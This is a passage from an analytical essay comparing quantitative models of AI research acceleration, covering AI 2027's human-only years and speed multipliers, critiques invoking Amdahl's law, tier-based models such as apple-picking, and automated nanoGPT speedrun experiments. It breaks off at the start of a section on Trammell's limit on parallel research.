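Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. They gave a 25 percent chance that it would lack some skills that people could teach it in about two years by building new training environments, without using more compute. They gave a 30 percent chance that those environments would need so much compute that algorithms would have to become more efficient first, which would take about five years. In the remaining 30 percent, the gap would be a scientific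 problem, such as how to learn from far less data or how to train on tasks whose results are hard to grade. They guessed that solving it would also take about five years, because game-playing AI had overcome many similar barriers over the previous decade.

They used a formula for the second stage. They assumed that people would need about ten years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best one. Those five years would raise cumulative research from ten years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on the logarithmic scale, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19 years of research.

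The result depends heavily on the guess that the step from median to best takes five years. If it took ten, the next stage would take 60 years. The 80 percent interval for the guess runs from one year to 25, and putting those values into the formula gives 2.3 and about 390 years. Almost all of the published range of 2.3 to 380 years therefore comes from uncertainty in this one guess.

For the last stage, they guessed how many further jumps of the same size superintelligence would require. They allowed a little under one jump for a lead over the whole field instead of one company, and about half a jump for the skills to spread from AI research to all other cognitive work. They then raised the total to 1.5 jumps, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.5. Lifland later explained the increase as an allowance for diminishing returns. The central values give about 80 years. The simulation gave a median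 of 95 years and an upper end of a million years, which seemed too high to them.

### How they estimated the multipliers

A superhuman coder could speed up coding about a hundredfold, but research would still have to wait for experiments to run and for people to interpret them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how far fast, plentiful coding could ease those limits. The company could give all its compute to its most urgent project for a while (a speedup of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2), and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They made a small deduction for the blind spots that copies of one system share. They multiplied these guesses to get 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

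The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They judged this too high and relied on two other calculations.

The calculation starts with everyone at the company working thirty times as fast, which leaves each person a thirtieth as much experimental compute per hour of working time. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60 percent of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for research at the leading companies, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. Their formula gives 26 percent, but the difference matters little. Thirty times 22 percent is a speedup of about 7. Having thirty times as many workers contributes another factor of 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best contributes a factor of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then roughly halved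 the product to account for lack of diversity, which left a multiplier of 26.

The other calculation used interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how many times faster AI would progress if each company had thirty copies of every employee, all working at thirty times normal speed. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert overall progress to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because every AI would match the best employee. This gave 24, and they settled on 25.

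They were surprised that the two results were so close, but both results include the same factor of 2.5, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They based that factor on the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. They counted half of that gap on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2.5, because real companies already employ some of the best researchers.

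The later multipliers depend on estimates from the same eight people, who put the gap due to research taste alone at a factor of 3.25. Two such gaps multiply to about ten, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of eight, reduced from about eighteen to allow for diminishing returns, raises it to 2,000.

The simulation treats all four multipliers as known exactly, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as one of its limitations. The wide published intervals for calendar time therefore reflect only uncertainty about human-only years.

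### How the multiplier rises within a stage

The second stage needs 19 human-only years, and its multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Its length depends on when the multiplier rises:

| Path of the multiplier | Length of the stage |
|---|---|
| Stays at 25 until the stage ends | 9.1 months |
| Rises exponentially with the share of work done | 3.6 months |
| Rises exponentially with calendar time | 2.3 months |
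| Jumps to 250 at the start | 0.9 months |

According to a footnote in the forecast, "the interpolation is done exponentially", which fits either of the two middle rows. The published medians show which one its authors used. If *p* is the share of the work done, the multiplier is 25 × 10^p, and the length of the stage is:

(19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 = 0.30 years

This matches the published median of 0.3 years, and the same method gives 0.16 years for the last stage, which also matches. Interpolating over calendar time would give 0.19 and 0.11 years. The forecast gives 56 years as the upper end of the interval for the second stage, but this is probably a misprint for 5.6, since 380 human-only years would take only about six years at these speeds. Six years also fits the forecast's range of dates for the superintelligent researcher, which ends in 2034.

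*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how compute growth affects agreements to restrain AI, uses a similar technique. Its capability scale runs from the full automation of coding to an AI that outperforms top experts in every scientific field. Research productivity rises exponentially between these two points, by a factor of ten in total. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. With constant compute, the same progress would take almost four years if research stayed at its starting speed.

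An exponential rise in the multiplier assumes that a half-finished stage brings half of the gain on a log scale. This is reasonable when progress consists of many small improvements, but much less so when the whole gain depends on one discovery, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind for some of the scientific problems in their first stage. If the multiplier stayed at 5 until such a discovery arrived, work that would take humans alone five years would take one year, instead of the six months implied by their interpolation.

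### Research that nobody has done

The estimates of human-only years cannot be tested directly, because no company will build a superhuman coder and then bar its staff from using it for years. Lifland said on the podcast that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to pose the question. Researchers cannot easily check the estimates against today's work either. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, told Lifland that METR could no longer properly measure how much AI speeds up its users, because nobody wanted to give up using it.

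Critics disagree about the direction of the error. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the human-only times are somewhat too long. Professional forecasters consulted for the supplement estimated a human-only time of 11.5 years for the second stage instead of 19, but expected the stage to last one calendar year instead of 0.3, so they must have assumed much lower multipliers.

The formula for the later stages implies a value of *r* that can be compared with the historical estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the best researcher to be about five times as productive as the median, a gap of 2.3 doublings. Closing that gap takes 0.6 of a doubling in cumulative research, so *r* is about 4, twice the top of the range that Eth and Davidson settled on for fixed hardware. At the same multipliers, the second stage would need about 60 human-only years and take eleven months if *r* were 2,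 or need about 200 human-only years and take just over three years if *r* were 1.2.

In defence of the higher figure, they argue that the historical estimates mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. Better algorithms also achieve things that older ones could not with any amount of compute. Even if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen studied the game for billions of years, they write, he would never play as well as the best chess engines. They cite Davidson as doubling *r* to account for such gains, and consider this adjustment too small. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI instead hold that *r* is near or below 1 once one accounts for experimental compute and data. The chess example shows that efficiency figures leave out something important, but it is not evidence of how much research it takes to find such algorithms, which also affects *r*.

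*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* offers a partial reconciliation. It estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of research tasks that AI can do and 1.07 for the amount of research AI does per unit of compute. Both estimates have wide uncertainty. In its model, the lower return eventually determines the rate of progress, so high returns on new abilities alone would not sustain an acceleration.

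Lifland had earlier tried to avoid judging human-only years. The unfinished simulation in *Pseudocode for the model*, from early 2024, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected gain in efficiency and its own times for design, programming, running and analysis. Ten research teams draw from the pool. A team with better research taste looks at more experiments before choosing the one with the highest expected gain per unit of researcher time. As AI improves, every stage of an experiment except running gets faster. This moves the judgement to smaller quantities that researchers could in principle measure. But Lifland still chose the constants so that a typical run without automation looked reasonable, and the approach was not explored further for lack of time.

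### Can research go 2,000 times faster?

The software engineer Steve Newman raised the best-known objection to the multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole. Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, with AI superhuman at 190 of them but little help with the other ten. If those ten made up 1 percent of the work, research could speed up at most a hundredfold.

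Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this argument and replied that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research even if it ran them no faster. Newman answered that research is not a product of two factors, and that better choices cannot make up for every slow activity.

Greenblatt's reply was more effective because it relied on the definition of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people at any activity that would otherwise hold up the work, while working thirty times as fast. If AI is little help with ten activities, the company has not reached the milestone yet. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a stricter milestone takes longer to reach, so Newman's objection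 now concerned W rather than s: the human-only times might need to be longer.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* prompted a similar exchange. Nathan Lambert argues there that such large multipliers would require research to depend entirely on efficient computation and fast implementation, whereas much of it consists of examining data and following hunches. In one of Lambert's language model projects, a small set of artificial training examples meant to teach instruction-following also improved the model's mathematics, a lucky find that no one could have reached by steadily optimising a score. Greenblatt replied that the forecast already assumes that coding alone brings only a fivefold speedup and that further gains require AI that can do the messy work too. Greenblatt still expected superhuman coders to bring a multiplier of about 3 rather than 5, and on balance expected a somewhat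 slower takeoff than in the forecast.

Even if AI can do every task, compute for experiments could still limit progress. Greenblatt thought that much better research taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than a hundred times as useful. His estimate extrapolates from the difference between median and top employees to systems far beyond any human. In another reply to Newman, a commenter imagined an AI company with today's compute but only 300 mediocre researchers, each working a hundred times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that if this company would fall far behind, one with far better and faster researchers should pull far ahead. Newman found this helpful but still suspected that it left out some necessary activities. The argument also assumes that gains above the human level are as large as losses below it, which is the point in dispute.

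The most extreme multiplier matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Using the central estimates of how long humans alone would need, the three stages together take about ten months. Capping the multiplier at 250 raises the total to thirteen months, capping it at 100 raises it to twenty months, and capping it at 25 raises it to about five years. The forecast of a takeoff within a year or two therefore depends on research going about a hundred times faster, which is far beyond anything the surveyed researchers had experienced.

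Newman's more general criticism was that the forecast stacks one guess on another, so confidence in the result should be lower than confidence in any single step. A commenter found the step from AI research to all other cognitive tasks under-argued. Lifland replied that skill at long and varied research projects should carry over to other fields, and that an AI able to learn from little data could quickly pick up the knowledge it lacked, but conceded that the supplement had not justified this thoroughly. Lifland also wrote that a later, larger survey, not yet public, had given similar results for the multipliers, although its respondents may have been less clear about the definitions. Lifland defended the forecast as flawed but better than any evidence or intuition available before it.

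### One stage after another

Adding up the time each stage takes assumes that work on a stage begins only when the previous one is complete. The first two milestones are in order by definition, since coding is part of research and a superhuman researcher must also be a superhuman coder. But a company can work on its AI's research taste while its coding is still imperfect. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly allow for this. They give a 15 percent chance that the first stage takes no time, and in their typical case the first superhuman coder already has better research taste than a quarter of the company's researchers.

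The time saved by overlapping stages depends on λ, the exponent that sets how much extra labour speeds up research. Suppose each of two stages would take the whole staff a year, so that doing them in sequence takes two years. If λ is 1, splitting the staff equally between the stages saves nothing, because both still finish after two years. If λ is 0.5, half the staff works at 71 percent of full speed, and both stages finish after about seventeen months. Where researchers duplicate much of each other's work, assuming a strict sequence therefore makes takeoff look slower than it would be.

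The forecast's successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), drops the sequence of stages. It uses the same formulas throughout, and milestones only mark points in the progress. Coding and research taste improve together, and the supply of compute can grow. Its condition for acceleration through research taste alone is a version of w < m. Suppose each stage is a tenfold improvement in software efficiency. The cumulative research required then grows by a factor of 10^β per stage, and better taste raises the rate of research by a factor of 10^M. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β, as Lifland explained on the podcast.

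This replaces the human-only years with quantities that researchers can at least partly estimate. The value of β comes from a fit to AI progress since the 2010s. The estimate of M combines surveys on how much research taste varies among employees with data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. The data are still thin, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding will be fully automated.

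The model's simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. With Lifland's settings, 26 percent of runs went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and 43 percent within three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy. In the August 2026 podcast episode, Lifland's median for the same interval was two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. That is longer than the median of about one year in *AI 2027*, partly because the new model starts counting earlier, when an AI can replace the company's coders but need not be thirty times as fast or thirty times as numerous.

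## Models that sort research into tiers of difficulty

An AI system may solve some research problems very quickly and others not at all, however long it runs. In tier models, AI can therefore run out of problems it can solve while many improvements remain. Models that add up stages instead assume that AI eventually finishes every stage, at whatever speed.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the others. A person can reach every apple but picks more slowly. The inputs are the amounts spent on people and on AI agents (x_H and x_A), the rates at which they find improvements (k_H and k_A), and the share of improvements within the agents' reach (h). The output is the share that nobody has found yet:

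remaining = h · e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−k_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick. Cunningham and Shetty write h and k as λ and r, which have other meanings in the smooth models.

Suppose that there are 100 improvements to find and agents can reach 40 of them. A million dollars of human research finds about a tenth of whatever remains, and agents search ten times as fast for the same money (k_H = 0.1 and k_A = 1, with spending in millions). The first million spent on agents finds 25 improvements, the second finds nine and the third finds three. A company gets the most for its money by paying for agents until another dollar spent on people would find just as much, and then switching to people. The switch comes when spending on agents reaches:

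x_A = (1/k_A) · ln[h·(k_A − k_H) / ((1 − h)·k_H)]

In the example, the threshold is $1.8 million, by which point the agents have found 33 of their 40 improvements. It doesn't depend on how much people have already found, because earlier human work thins out the high and low apples equally.

Cunningham and Shetty measure the agents' contribution by the amount of human labour needed to make the same progress. In this example, the $1.8 million spent on agents is worth $4.1 million of human research. Doubling the spending on agents raises that only to $4.9 million, and no amount of spending could raise it above $5.1 million. If people and agents start from the same place with equal budgets, the agents lead until each side has spent about $5.1 million, when the people overtake them. Cunningham and Shetty use this crossover point to measure an agent's capability. They see roughly the same pattern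 in results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks attempted by both people and agents. For agents in March 2026, they put the equivalent human effort at about a week in one passage and about a month in another, based on what they call a "very loose reading of the evidence".

Better AI permanently speeds up progress in the smooth models, but in this one a new generation of agents produces a jump, after which people carry on at their old rate, still finding a tenth of what remains for each million dollars spent. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother than a series of jumps, partly because companies release new models often and partly because each human discovery can give agents something new to refine. The model leaves out the help AI gives people with their own research.

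The model can be fitted into Jones's equation by defining the level of software as:

A = [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β)

With human effort alone, each doubling of cumulative effort then multiplies A by the same factor, as in the smooth models, and *r* equals 1/β. For agents, *r* is not constant. If β is 1, *r* is 1 for people, but doubling the agents' budget from $1.8 million to $3.6 million raises A by only 21 percent, or 0.28 of a doubling, and each further doubling raises it by less. A forecaster who estimates *r* from decades of human research and applies it to AI researchers therefore assumes that the AI can reach everything people can.

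### Agents that grow taller

Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which agents work on AI itself, so the robot grows taller by eating the apples. Each period is one generation of AI models. Agents pick every apple up to their height, people pick some of those above it, and the total harvest so far, *a*, determines the height of the next generation:

next height = b · (a − a₀)

Here a₀ is the minimum harvest needed to build a useful robot, and *b* is the height that each further apple adds. If one generation reaches higher than the last by a small amount δ, and *f* is the density of apples at that height, the agents pick f·δ more apples, which makes the next generation taller by b·f·δ. The gains grow from one generation to the next if b·f is greater than 1, so an acceleration can start in a dense patch of apples and end when the agents reach a sparse patch above it.

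This condition is too lenient where people have already picked some of the apples. Under the model's own harvest formula, if people have taken half the apples at some height, agents gain only the other half, so the patch must be twice as dense to keep the process going. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as only a proof of concept, with no estimate of *b* or *f*.

They suggest how the density of low apples might vary across AI research. Pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, probably has few, because testing whether a change will work at full scale is slow and expensive. Better prompts, and better software for running a finished model, are cheap to test, so agents can find improvements by trial and error. Rapid progress on prompts and software would then be a poor guide to progress on pretraining.

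### Overlapping S-curves

The robot's reach is a sharp cutoff, so agents pick everything below it and nothing above it. A more gradual model gives each category of work an S-curve that maps the capability of today's AI to how much that AI improves its successor. AI contributes little to a category while it is too weak for the work, then a great deal, then little again once the useful improvements are mostly gone. The categories might run from fixing bugs in training code, through cleaning data and optimising kernels, to original research ideas. Each tier opens gradually as its curve steepens.

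The slopes of the curves add up, as the strengths of feedback loops do in the smooth models, so several categories together can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. The acceleration ends when those curves flatten, unless AI has by then reached the steep part of another category's curve.

The model is most useful for short-range forecasts. If AI has only just learned to do some kind of work, the current models were trained mostly without AI's help on that work, and the next ones will be the first to benefit. In 2026 this seemed true of many categories, which suggested fast progress in the near term. The model is much less useful for later years, because forecasters have to place every curve by judgement, on axes without units, and can list only the kinds of work they already know. Categories nobody has thought of yet could keep progress going for longer than the listed curves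 suggest.

### An example with three tiers

A small example shows how much depends on where the tiers begin. Suppose there are 40 easy problems, 80 medium ones and 160 hard ones. An AI system starts with 20 capability points and gains one each time it or a person solves a problem. In each round of research, the AI solves half as many problems as it has points, rounded down, if enough problems are within its reach. People solve four hard problems every round. Each solution improves algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage, so growth accelerates when the number of solutions per round rises.

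The versions with separated and overlapping tiers differ only in how many points AI needs to reach the medium and hard problems. In both, AI can reach the easy problems from the start. It can reach the medium problems at 80 points and the hard ones at 200 when the tiers are separated, compared with 40 and 90 when they overlap.

| Round | Problems solved, separated tiers | Problems solved, overlapping tiers |
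|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 | 4 | 47 |
| 5 | 4 | 70 |
| 6 | 44 | 97 (all solved) |
| 7 | 44 | |
| 8 to 15 | 4 per round | |
| 16 | 100 (all solved) | |

With overlapping tiers, AI always has new problems to work on, and the number solved grows by about half each round until the problems run out. With separated tiers, AI exhausts the easy problems at 72 points, then waits two rounds while people supply the eight missing points. It exhausts the medium problems at 168 points but needs 200, so the next plateau lasts eight rounds. Without people, the separated run would stop permanently at 60 points, while the overlapping run would still finish, one round later than it does with them.

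The length of a plateau is the gap in points divided by the speed of whoever is still making progress. If AI that cannot solve hard problems still helps people solve them four times as fast, the eight-round plateau shrinks to two rounds. So exhausting a tier is a serious obstacle only if the gap is wide and AI is of little help to the people crossing it.

### Kokotajlo's simulation

In Kokotajlo's *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, a program that runs on a laptop, the gaps arise by chance instead of being chosen by whoever builds the example. Each research project is a list of tasks of various types. At first, a civilisation can do only some types of task, each at its own speed. When it finishes a project, it receives a random set of task types with a random speed for each. It adopts any speed that is higher than its current one for that type, and it can now do any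 type that is new to it. Completing projects thus makes other projects possible, with no fixed order of tiers.

The program includes several sources of diminishing returns. Harder projects need exponentially more tasks and more types of task. The civilisation finishes the easy projects first. As it gets faster at a task, a random bonus becomes less likely to increase its speed further. A user can also block improvement on some types of task, either permanently or until technology reaches a set level. The program offers four settings for research effort. The civilisation can work on every feasible project at once, work on 100 at a time, or increase its effort with either the number of completed projects or the average speed of tasks.

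In most of Kokotajlo's runs, the number of completed projects grew exponentially or faster. Some runs followed a steady exponential trend and then rose almost vertically. The share of tasks that research had sped up instead climbed from 0 to 100 percent in an uneven but roughly straight line. Runs stagnated only very early on. Explosive growth still occurred when a substantial share of tasks stayed off limits, and when effort did not grow with technology. Both results surprised Kokotajlo.

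A likely reason is that projects need different mixtures of tasks. If some tasks remain slow, the civilisation can still finish projects that don't involve them, and those projects bring bonuses that make other projects possible. This is the overlapping case, with many small tiers. An early civilisation has few types of task to combine, so it is more likely to get stuck. But counting completed projects gives equal weight to a project that avoids every bottleneck and one that removes the worst of them. Building a better AI system may require particular tasks even if they remain slow, in which case the simulation is too optimistic.

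Kokotajlo based each impression on only a handful of runs of the model, did not compare the settings systematically, and worried that the results depended on hastily chosen probability distributions. The model also makes progress harder than it should be, because each project has just one list of tasks, whereas real researchers can often replace some thinking with a brute-force computer search.

### niplav's search over a landscape

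Plateaus are much more common in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2020). The model represents possible AI algorithms as points on a landscape and their intelligence as height. The program generates the landscape, in one to eight dimensions, with a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges. An AI system starts at a random point. At each time step, its computing resources grow by 0.1 percent and it takes one step uphill if it can. It then searches every point in a box around itself and moves to the highest. The number of points in the box grows with the square of the system's intelligence, which is its height multiplied by its resources.

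The system climbs to a local peak and stays there until its resources have grown enough for the box it searches to include a higher peak. It then jumps to that peak and, because it is now more intelligent, immediately searches a much larger box. Slow growth from outside therefore opens the next tier, and the width of the gap is the distance between peaks.

niplav ran the model once on each of 14 landscapes, for 2,048 steps, during which resources grew about eightfold. Nine runs contained sudden jumps after the first step: four had one, four had two, and one had three. In one run, the second jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent. The five runs without jumps took place on the five smallest landscapes, all with fewer than 300,000 points, while every landscape with more than a million points produced at least one. In the small one-dimensional landscapes, a system with an intelligence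 of 100 already searches 10,000 points in each direction, so it soon finds the highest peak and has nowhere left to go.

The link between size and jumps is suggestive, but fourteen single runs are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the number of dimensions. The landscape is a greater weakness. Neighbouring points have similar heights, and hardly any point has a height of zero, whereas niplav thinks that most possible algorithms would have no intelligence and a very few would have a great deal. niplav rates confidence in the piece as "highly unlikely". The runs show that a search which improves itself can spend most of its time on plateaus, but they don't show how often real AI research would.

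### Karpathy's training experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment that resembles automating the easiest tier of research. An agent spent two days tuning the training code of nanochat, a small open-source language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent changed the code, trained a model for about five minutes, kept the change if the model predicted text better, and undid it if not. By Karpathy's account, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied those changes together to a model twice as deep, which cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) reported the same three figures.

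According to Cunningham and Shetty, most of the changes were small adjustments to numerical settings, and a few only changed the random seed, which usually helps only by luck. Karpathy wrote that the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", but that the improvements were real and that earlier manual tuning had missed them. A speedup from 2.02 hours to 1.80 is a sixth of a doubling. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, that is about a month of progress, although frontier companies have probably made many similar adjustments to their own models already. The project's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* shows a larger gain shortly before, when a change of training dataset cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27 percent.

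The agent had searched for two days, so it may not have found every improvement in its tier. In a second round, Karpathy told it to look for ideas in another project, where people had been competing to train a similar model quickly. Training time fell again, to 1.65 hours, and this time some of the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The agent could evidently use deeper ideas once someone had pointed it to them.

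*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a larger experiment on the same competition, the nanoGPT speedrun. The company ran two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a version in which entrants may change the training method but not the model or the data. Over about 10,000 runs, the agents cut the required training steps to 2,930, compared with a human record of 2,990. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents made progress again in later phases, when they could combine and tune the methods that human competitors kept publishing.

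This is the best available example of an exhausted tier that people reopened, but it is imperfect because some of the failures had little to do with hard ideas. Claude repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions, for a total of about 22 hours in one phase. Both agents sometimes abandoned a promising method before tuning it properly. Better supervision could have let the agents get further before they stalled, even with the same underlying models.

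### One scale of difficulty or two?

The apple-picking model ranks every improvement on a single scale of difficulty and assumes that, until agents surpass people, people can reach every improvement that agents can. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as an improvement that is easy for the agent, without saying what makes it easy. This definition keeps the equation correct, but nobody can know the limit of what agents can reach without first running them.

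The available evidence suggests that people and AI find different things difficult. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an AI agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that human competitors had missed for months. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. Most people would put an open research problem in a high tier of difficulty, but this one was clearly specified and the agents could test their ideas. The difficulty of a problem for AI may depend more on how fast and clear the feedback is than on how deep the idea is.

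If the two scales differ, the apple-picking model would underestimate how far agents can go, because it leaves out improvements that agents can find and people in practice do not. The stage models have a related problem because they measure the remaining work in human-only years. AI might quickly finish a stage that would take people decades if progress in it is easy to test, but it might also be held up by a stage that people would finish in a year, if that stage depends on judgement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that sceptics worry most about AI being held up in this way, because current systems most clearly lack research taste and the ability to choose problems, which are also the abilities most likely to drive a takeoff.

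### From easy improvements to hard ones

Easy improvements can add up to a large speedup. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set on the main track of the nanoGPT speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21, or almost nine-tenths of the progress measured in doublings. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

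But many of the easy steps were easy only because people outside the competition had already done the hard work. One record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, which made training about 30 percent faster. METR counts this as a shallow contribution, although writing the library took considerable skill. Ideas imported directly from other work sped up training by a factor of 6.7, while ideas invented within the competition contributed a factor of only 1.6. AIs that had taken over all AI research could not rely on outsiders for such ideas and tools. One of the invented ideas, the training method Muon, also spread to much larger commercial models, so its value within the competition understates its importance.

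Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent along with a person. None is deep by METR's classification, but this is only weak evidence that agents find only easy improvements. METR points out that recent human records chosen at random would look much the same, and that nobody has published how many failed attempts or how much computing power lay behind the four. Agents were also improving quickly. *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company Recursive had an automated system that set records on nanochat, the nanoGPT speedrun and a group of kernel benchmarks without adjustments for each task. However, neither setting a record nor the size of a gain shows how deep the underlying idea is. Cunningham and Shetty mention a benchmark task on which an agent made a program 142 times faster just by replacing ordinary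 Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library.

The three-tier example shows why early gains alone are a weak basis for a forecast. Its two runs are identical for the first two rounds, so a curve fitted to those rounds would predict the same future for both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from early data when self-improvement will level off, and at what performance. Such laws would need information about the next tier as well as the current rate of success. In a METR note on their paper about recursive self-improvement, a group of economists list skills useful only for research among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

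Public competitions could supply some of the missing data. METR proposes starting agents from chosen points in the speedrun's history, with much larger computing budgets than anyone has publicly tried, and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same points. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how much further each one gets before its progress levels off. If successive generations levelled off after the equivalent of one week, one month and four months of human work, tiers would be opening faster than agents exhausted them. If they levelled off after one week, one month and five weeks, that would suggest a gap in the tiers ahead. Even the first pattern would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because training compute has also been growing.

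## Whether discoveries depend on one another as the models assume

In the tier models, AI has to solve easier problems before it can reach harder ones. The usual argument for the smooth growth equation instead assumes that researchers can work on many problems independently. The difference matters most when automation suddenly enlarges the research workforce, because a huge workforce can work on many problems at once but cannot start on a problem until its prerequisites are solved.

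### Four dependence assumptions

Takeoff models make one of four assumptions about how discoveries depend on one another, or mix several of them:

- In a strict chain, each discovery needs the one before it.
- Independent discoveries can come in any order, or all at once.
- In a branching network, each discovery has its own prerequisites, so some have to come in sequence while others can proceed side by side.
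- With joint payoffs, a discovery brings little benefit until researchers combine it with others or use it in a much larger training run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the milestones of the *AI 2027* forecast in a strict sequence, but they say nothing about the order of discoveries between two milestones. Eth and Davidson assume that problems are independent and use the exponent λ to account for duplicated work. Lifland's early simulation, *Pseudocode for the model*, comes even closer to independence, because no experiment in its pool makes another one possible or pointless.

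Kokotajlo's *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* represents research as a branching network in which finished projects make others possible. Davidson and colleagues also use a network, but theirs links whole sectors, such as software and chip design, and sets no order for discoveries within each sector.

Discoveries whose benefits depend on one another are rarer in takeoff models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part uses 50 units of compute, for a total of 100. If AI cuts one part's use to a tenth, the total falls to 55. Even if that part needed no compute, the total would still be 50, so further progress would require a discovery about the other part. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, treat the search for new ideas in general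 as a search through a vast space of combinations, in which AI helps scientists predict where to look. The number of combinations grows quickly. For example, twelve optional changes to a training method make 4,096 different methods.

### Twelve discoveries and a hundred teams

Suppose a company needs twelve discoveries, each taking one team a month. The team spends half the month thinking and programming, and half waiting for experiments. A single team needs a year in every case. The table shows what happens if the company has a hundred teams, and then if those teams also think ten times as fast.

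| How the discoveries depend on one another | 100 teams | 100 teams thinking ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict chain of twelve | 12 months | 6.6 months |
| Four chains of three | 3 months | 1.65 months |
| One discovery that makes the other eleven possible | 2 months | 1.1 months |
| Twelve independent discoveries | 1 month | 0.55 months |

Extra teams shorten only work that can be done in parallel. They don't help with a strict chain, where 99 of them have to wait. Faster thinking shortens every step of every chain, but it doesn't make the experiments run faster, so the strict chain would still take six months even if thinking took no time. Yudkowsky drew the same contrast in 2013. *New report*, the announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists among its subjects how returns on speed, or "serial causal depth", differ from returns on parallelism.

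No constant value of λ can describe these cases. With independent discoveries, a hundred teams work twelve times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.54. Ten thousand teams would work no faster than twelve teams, because there are only twelve discoveries to make, but a λ of 0.54 implies that they would work 144 times as fast as one team.

The same example weakens a common argument for large speedups. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers, or if they worked ten times more slowly. But losing researchers can slow progress much more than adding them speeds it up. A company with ten teams needs two months to make the twelve independent discoveries. With one team it would need twelve months, and with a hundred it would still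 need one month. The argument is stronger for speed, since researchers who work faster or slower change how long every discovery takes.

The example also assumes that a discovery takes a month however many teams work on it. But if teams spend most of that month guessing, extra teams can get through even a strict chain of discoveries faster. Suppose every guess has the same small chance of success, and one team needs a month on average. A hundred teams would need about seven hours if they all tried different things, but still a month if they all tried the same things in the same order. So the value of a large workforce depends on how well teams avoid repeating one another's work, as well as on how discoveries depend on one another.

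### Trammell's limit on parallel research

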